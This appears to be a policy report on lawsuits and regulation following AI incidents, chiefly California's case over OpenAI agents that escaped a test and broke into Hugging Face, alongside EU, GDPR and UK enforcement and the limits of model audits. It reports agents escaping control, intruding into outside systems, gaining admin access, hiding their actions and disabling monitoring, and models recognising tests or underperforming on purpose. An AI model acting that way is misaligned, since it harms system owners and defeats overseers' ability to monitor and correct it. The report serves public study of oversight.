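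Alabama, one of the 15, also subpoenaed OpenAI's documents. In California, Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The company said it looked forward to giving the state information and had already notified the affected organisations.

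### *People v. OpenAI*

On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI instead tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the break-in, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

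The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. The California Department of Justice wrote in the complaint that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. That cost is spread across many computer owners, each of whom pays only a little more for security.

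Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but it would have little reason to spend money protecting everyone else's computers. To show that the break-in was not a single accident, the state alleges other intrusions, into databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government systems that held health information. IBTimes UK reports that the last group includes intrusions into Australian government websites in June 2026. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

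California wants the judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models. The state also wants the company to return any money it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report on the lawsuit in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Both figures cover losses of control, not attacks, and depend on what a company chooses to count. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* mentions six reports of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published in September, but also "tens of thousands"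 of incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell how many of the 80-plus incidents were serious.

California says it could not find out either, because OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of. OpenAI says it cooperated. The lawsuit may help settle this, since each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

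The caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. The reason may be that the break-in is hard to fit within SB 53's definitions. Nobody has reported a death or injury from it, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind of reportable incident, deceiving the developer, fits best, since the agents reportedly tried to hide what they had done. But the state would then have to prove that this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

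The state could still use SB 53 in the case through the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI didn't follow its published framework, it violated SB 53, and the state could argue that the violation was also an "unlawful" business practice. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which would matter under SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework. As of early December, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

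According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for the company, complained that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the big developers have recognised. He is partly right, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026), a Turkish report that cites the BBC. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

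A company can be held liable even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tugs had none. But OpenAI's reply weakens Bonta's explanation of the break-in, which he blames on "an internal culture at OpenAI". Similar incidents at three rivals suggest either that the problem is partly technical or that the rivals have the same culture. Either way, an order against OpenAI alone would leave much of the danger in place.

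Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a company study, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A company that published less would have given the state less to quote, so lawsuits like this one may discourage developers from being candid. Compulsory reporting would reduce that problem, but only for incidents that meet the legal definition.

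### The chatbot lawsuits

Most state lawsuits against AI companies are about what chatbots say to their users. Kentucky brought the first in January 2026, against Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The state alleged that the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while they exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Prosecutors had already read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people and shooting six others at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida also named Sam Altman as a defendant and wants to hold him personally liable. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* describes the ten counts, which include deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

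Florida's complaint focuses on design decisions. It alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default, that the free version had no age check and that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to beat a Google launch. University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's own page on parental controls. OpenAI has said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

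The parties spent the first months disputing which court should hear the case. Florida had sued only under state law, but in July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that one count depended on the federal children's privacy law. Florida called this a delaying tactic. By mid-September, a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Altman can still argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him.

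On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders the state wants. The first would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Most of the others concern users, such as orders to end ChatGPT's availability to minors in Florida and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. To support its request, Florida quoted Altman's calls for governments to help slow the industry down, and told OpenAI that the state was "answering your cry for help".

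OpenAI had already paused the training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion, but it resumed three days later, on 1 October. Florida wants the restriction to last as long as the case, but the law it relies on provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", so OpenAI could probably continue to train models elsewhere. The judge would also have to decide who could approve a model and by what standard, which no Florida law spells out. The motion still appears to be pending.

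Other states coordinated their work. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), all eight states allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people.

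Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) adds that the states accuse the chatbot of giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to kill themselves or others. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Nebraska's complaint also relies on a state law about the design of online services for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that Arizona argues OpenAI let commercial priorities displace its public-interest mission. Arizona doesn't supervise OpenAI as a charity, so it can use the mission only as evidence. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them.

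No court has decided these cases yet, but a lawsuit against Meta shows what a state can win. New Mexico sued the company over harm to children on its social media platforms and kept the case in state court. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August 2026 the state won a further $567 million public-nuisance order, according to Tom's Hardware. These cases take time. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, more than two and a half years before that order.

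### Why harm to users is easier to plead

Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed the August letter about the Hugging Face break-in. Although they could have sued over the break-in, they built their cases around ChatGPT's users and cited cybersecurity incidents as further evidence of carelessness.

If a 15-year-old in Iowa tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself and it helps her plan how, the state can show a court the conversation, the advertisement that called the product safe, and the hospital bill. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco, Iowa may have no injured resident and no documents of its own to show, and would then have to argue that something worse might happen to Iowans later.

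| | Chatbot lawsuits | California's case over the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Users, many of them children | Anyone who relies on a connected computer |
| Evidence available before suing | Chat logs, the product itself, families' accounts | OpenAI's publications, Hugging Face's account, a few dozen redacted messages |
| Cause of the harm | Disputed, since the user also made choices | Clear for the break-in; a forecast for future harm |
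| Likely defences | Free speech, other causes of the injury | Harm too speculative, a problem for the whole industry |
| Orders a judge could make | Age checks, warnings, design changes | New rules for testing and monitoring models |

In the chatbot cases, OpenAI can argue that a troubled person might have done the same thing without ChatGPT, and that a chatbot's words are protected speech. California has less trouble proving causation, because OpenAI ran the test itself and no user was involved in the break-in. The state has more difficulty showing that further incidents are likely and serious enough to make the testing a nuisance.

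The October lawsuits also try to use harm to users to address the wider risk. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, the states want OpenAI barred from developing AI models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A court order normally has to address the wrong the state has proved. A judge who finds that ChatGPT misled parents in Nebraska could order age checks without much difficulty, but would need a further reason to restrict research on models that no child has used.

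In California's claim, the remedy fits the wrong more closely, since the state accuses OpenAI of unsafe testing and asks for safer testing. But this claim also began with an identifiable victim. If the agents had escaped without touching anyone else's systems, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report to the FBI, and Bonta might never have known to investigate.

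## What can European and British authorities do?

The European Commission can investigate an AI developer even if there is no victim, and it can see the developer's files without suing. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. But members of the public have almost no formal way to trigger these powers. They have stronger rights under data protection law, which Europeans have used against AI companies since 2023.

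### The Commission's powers over models

Article 53 of the Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires makers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A model normally counts as one of the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

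| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether the company complies |
| 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU |
| 93 | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary; a demand to reduce a risk must follow a test that raised serious concern |
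| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If it deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, misleads the Commission, refuses access or ignores a measure |

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left these four articles unchanged. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three powers as an escalating sequence. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and use its formal powers only if the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

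The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for investigating a developer. If the AI Office thinks, for example, that a company has understated its model's hacking ability, it first demands the test results. If these don't settle the question, the Commission can order the company to provide access to the model, and the order must specify the kind of access and the deadline. Access can extend to everything the company's employees can reach, including the model's weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. If the tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can require a fix or take the model off the European market. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages.

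In an emergency, the Commission can block a model's release before it opens formal proceedings if it has evidence of a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach of the Act. California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge to block a release.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine within five years of the breach. That period restarts whenever the Commission takes a formal step, such as requesting documents, but the total cannot exceed about ten years.

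The Omnibus did add powers over AI systems, meaning products such as ChatGPT that a company builds around a model. Articles 75a to 75d let the AI Office inspect and seal a company's premises, question its staff and order it to preserve records. A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses, or about €2.7 million a day for the same €20 billion company. These powers apply when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading developers do most of their research elsewhere.

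### Can a citizen start a case?

Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 85*. But only the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and its *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints only about AI systems. It excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model makers' duties. A father who thinks a chatbot is manipulating his daughter can therefore complain, but the tool does not accept a complaint that the company has not checked whether its next model could escape from a test.

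The authority doesn't have to reach a decision, even on a valid complaint. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint or doesn't update them on it for three months.

Article 89 lets downstream providers, companies that build products on someone else's model, complain about the model's maker. A complaint must be signed and give reasons. If it leads the Commission to open a case, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the case. But a company that depends on OpenAI's model may not want to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps these files for ten years and that the accused company can read them when it defends itself.

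A campaign group might qualify as a downstream provider by building a simple app on the model it wants to complain about. The Act's definition covers free products, so the group would not need to be a business. But it would have to release a real product and accept the legal duties that come with it. No group appears to have tried this.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, it can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all members take part. A third of the members can start a request for information from a developer. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. Anyone can write to the panel's members, but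 they have no duty to reply.

Employees and contractors of a model maker have a better route than the public. In November 2025 the Commission launched a whistleblower tool that lets people with a professional connection to the company report a breach anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). National authorities can also ask the AI Office to investigate. For AI systems, the Omnibus gives the office four months to tell the authority whether it will act, but the answer does not go to the citizen who first complained.

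A citizen would also struggle to make the Commission act by suing it. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), an importer of clementines challenged a Commission decision on customs duties. The EU's Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because anyone could import clementines, so the decision did not concern the importer individually. That test still applies to most private challenges to decisions addressed to someone else, and it almost necessarily excludes people defending an interest they share with the general public.

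An ordinary person or campaign group therefore has no formal right to start a case against a model maker. They can still send evidence informally to the AI Office, which can open an investigation on its own initiative. A Commission official told Soares that the office would monitor concerns raised by EU citizens (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

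### The first use of the new powers

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said at the end of the month that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission could not yet compel either company to say more.

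The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers under the EU AI Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers before the Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two groups of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. More than 30 other companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, because they had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks.

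*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). California had the same complaint about OpenAI but had to issue a subpoena and then sue, while the Commission could threaten a fine immediately. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or restricted a model under these powers.

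The Commission may not be able to punish either company for the break-ins themselves. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' tests out of reach. But the exemption may not go that far. Companies must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. OpenAI had also already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in its test, and Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce that model's risks.

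The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine a company for running a dangerous test on a model it never released, but it could probably still demand the test results as evidence about models already on sale.

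The Commission must also be willing to use its powers against American companies. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" these companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Before August, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking her to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

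### What data protection authorities have achieved

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI before the AI Act applied. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form for people to object to the use of their data for training.

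The full investigation lasted until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had not been open enough with users and had not reported the data leak to the Garante. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and in March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision. Three years after the emergency order, the clearest results of the case were the changes OpenAI had made in the first four weeks.

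Complaints by individuals also move slowly, partly because of how the GDPR divides the work. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead for the whole EU. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users in February 2024, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now leads most cases against it.

In April 2024, noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure. ChatGPT kept getting the person's date of birth wrong, and OpenAI said it could not correct the mistake. Austria passed the complaint to Ireland, which received it in September and was still handling it the following March. That month, noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely said that he had murdered two of his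 children, along with true details about his family. Both complaints rest on a person's right to accurate data, so each needed someone whom the model had described wrongly.

The DPC acted faster when it wanted to stop a company from using data. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to halt the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent. Noyb also filed nine complaints, asking among other things what would happen to data that X had already used.

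A German consumer association has also gone to court before a company started training. In May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused in a preliminary ruling, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest in the data and that users could opt out. But the association got a hearing and a reasoned answer four days before the training was due to start. Nobody could have obtained such a hearing or answer under the AI Act about a model that might escape.

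### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators opened cases within weeks.

| Authority | Opened | Main question |
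|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January 2026 | Did X protect people in Britain from illegal images, as the Online Safety Act requires? |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Did X assess and reduce the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires? |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator | 3 February 2026 | Did X and xAI use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? |
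| Ireland's DPC | 17 February 2026 | Did X comply with the GDPR when people's photographs were turned into sexual images? |

X restricted image editing to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X took both steps before any regulator had made a finding. Ministers in several countries were threatening action by then, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so it's hard to say which pressure led X to act.

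Investigations under the Digital Services Act can take years. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023. Two years later it issued its first fine, €120 million, over matters unrelated to Grok. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, got a binding order over the Grok images much sooner by suing X and xAI in Amsterdam. In March 2026 the court ordered them to stop Grok from producing such images of people in the Netherlands without consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day they disobeyed. Because Grok was already on the market, Offlimits had been able to test it and show that it could still make a video of this kind shortly before the hearing.

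The Grok images also changed the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms, which include X, so a woman whose photograph Grok undresses can now complain directly to the AI Office, which can fine X.

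### The European Ombudsman

Any EU citizen or resident, or any organisation registered in the EU, can complain free of charge to the European Ombudsman if the AI Office ignores them. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Complainants must have contacted the institution first and must complain within two years of learning the facts.

If a campaign group sends the Commission's AI Office evidence that a developer has hidden a serious incident and hears nothing for a year, the European Ombudsman can question the Commission, inspect its file and recommend that it reply. The ombudsman can also examine a refusal to release documents, but it cannot question the developer, order the Commission to open a case or decide whether a model is safe. If the Commission rejects a recommendation, the ombudsman's last resort is a report to the European Parliament.

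The ombudsman can examine how the Commission makes rules as well as how it applies them. In November 2025 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including one that weakened companies' sustainability reporting duties. The Commission had skipped parts of its own procedure for gathering evidence and consulting the public. The finding did not cover the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed only days earlier, also without a full impact assessment. A similar complaint about AI rules could help campaigners who were left out of the process, although it would not undo a law that Parliament had already adopted.

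### What British regulators can demand

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In July 2024 the government announced plans for binding rules on developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not published a bill. No British regulator has a general power to test a frontier model before release or to keep it off the market because it is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tests models only with the developers' agreement. Regulators can demand a good deal from AI companies, but only on subjects that existing laws cover.

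| Regulator | When it can act | What it can demand | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | The company uses personal data | Documents, interviews and inspections | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom | People search, share content or view pornography on the service | Documents, interviews and demonstrations or tests of algorithms | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Competition and Markets Authority | The company breaks consumer or competition law, or has a powerful position in a digital market | Documents and, from companies it has designated as powerful, tests | 10% of worldwide turnover |

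The Grok case exposed a gap in Ofcom's powers. Ofcom could investigate the images on X, because users share content there. In February 2026 it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate website and app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. Later that month the government said it would close the gap. That change concerns what chatbots produce for their users, so laboratory experiments would still fall outside the Act.

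Whether British authorities can act against a company depends more on how it treats people in Britain than on where it is based. The Information Commissioner's Office fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal, a British appeal court, held that UK data protection law could apply to Clearview even though its clients were foreign police forces and government agencies.

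Even so, British regulators would have had few powers to use if OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company instead of Hugging Face. The ICO could have investigated if the agents had taken personal data, but not if they had only copied the answers to a test. The police could have considered the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but its offence of unauthorised access to a computer requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says its agents acted unexpectedly. The company could have sued for its own losses, but no regulator could have demanded the logs of the agents' other escapes just to find out whether the public was at risk.

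## What can an outsider find out about a model the developer controls?

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring instruments to two Volkswagen diesels and drove them around California. One of the cars emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone could borrow or hire the same cars that were on sale. But someone who suspects that a frontier model is dangerous may have no way to get hold of it.

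### Why a model is harder to inspect than a car

A developer's most capable models may be unavailable to anyone outside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. An unreleased model can still harm outsiders, because an agent running on it can reach strangers' computers if it gets onto the internet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model.

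Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (chunks of text) instead of 10 million during simulated cyberattacks, and their results improved by up to 59%. A poor score can therefore come from a weak model or from too little testing effort, so a developer that wanted a reassuring score could get one by limiting that effort.

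Models can also often tell when someone is testing them, without being programmed to. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Developers have released much more capable models since then.

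A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, describes one check for this problem in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote down as it worked, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The check works only if models keep writing their reasoning in a form people can follow.

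Finally, the model may change after the test. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models could differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved, so the improvement was probably real. A test of the older version would have understated what the newer one could do.

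### What a hundred clean tests prove

Suppose an engineer runs the email assistant from the earlier example 100 times, and it never copies a customer's address book. If the fault occurs with probability *p* on each use, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.0295. The engineer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the fault occurs in less than about 3% of uses. Over a million uses, there could be as many as about 30,000 leaks.

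A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the assistant leaks once in 1,000 uses, a run of 100 tests will miss the fault about nine times in ten, but a million uses will produce about 1,000 leaks.

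Even this calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and an engineer who tests only English emails learns little about Portuguese ones. The calculation also fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps searching for a wording that works.

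An outsider learns much more from a single failure than from a clean run, because a failure proves that the fault exists. One successful attack, for example, proves that the model can carry it out. Testing is therefore more useful to a public representative who wants to show that a model is dangerous than to one who has to confirm that it is safe.

### What each kind of access can prove

Black-box access means sending a model questions and reading its answers. An early paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024), argued that auditors also need "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to records such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The table divides these kinds of access more finely and adds interviews.

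| Access | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | That the version on sale has a fault or an ability | What the safeguards hide, and anything unreleased |
| Deeper query access: safeguards off, reasoning visible, models not yet released | What the model can do for someone who gets round the safeguards | Abilities that the testers failed to draw out |
| Model internals | That the model has an ability that questions alone did not reveal | What most of the model's billions of numbers mean |
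| Training records | What the developer rewarded, how fast its models are improving, whether a model had already seen the test | How the model behaves in use |
| Incident logs | What went wrong, and when | Whatever the logs failed to record |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about a problem, and what they did about it | How often the problem occurs |

Outsiders can sometimes get the evidence they need from the public product. Offlimits won its Dutch case over Grok partly by using Grok to make a forbidden video. But a developer can close a tester's account, and its safeguards may stop the tester from seeing what the model would do for someone who bypassed them.

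Testers with access to a model's weights can train it a little further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. They can also calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to a question will make a bad answer more likely. The European Commission can order a developer to provide this access. An American attorney general would probably have to fight for it in court, because developers regard the weights as their most valuable secret.

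Incident logs record what a model did outside tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine some of its internal records. Their report revealed the scale of the attack, although they called their investigation "brief", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders may never learn of other incidents, since OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control but had published only 27.

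Logs are also only as reliable as the systems that record them, and the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide what they had done. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* announced that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this attack when it tested the monitors, and the next one may look different.

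A developer's staff can explain records that would otherwise mean little to an outsider. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR (2026) and showed it five passages that the public could not read. However, METR had acknowledged after a similar review in 2025 that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses only in-house. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second level for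 the most advanced.

### The AI Security Institute's tests of Astra

AISI, a British government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is its hardest simulated company network, which the designers secured and built with no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that AISI completed, and did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

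AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the result measures what Astra is able to do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get it to do. The simulated company had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A real company with good defences would be harder to break into, though not every company has them.

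The tests still gave the public a check on OpenAI's own rating that it could not have produced for itself. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. AISI concluded that its own results support the Critical rating.

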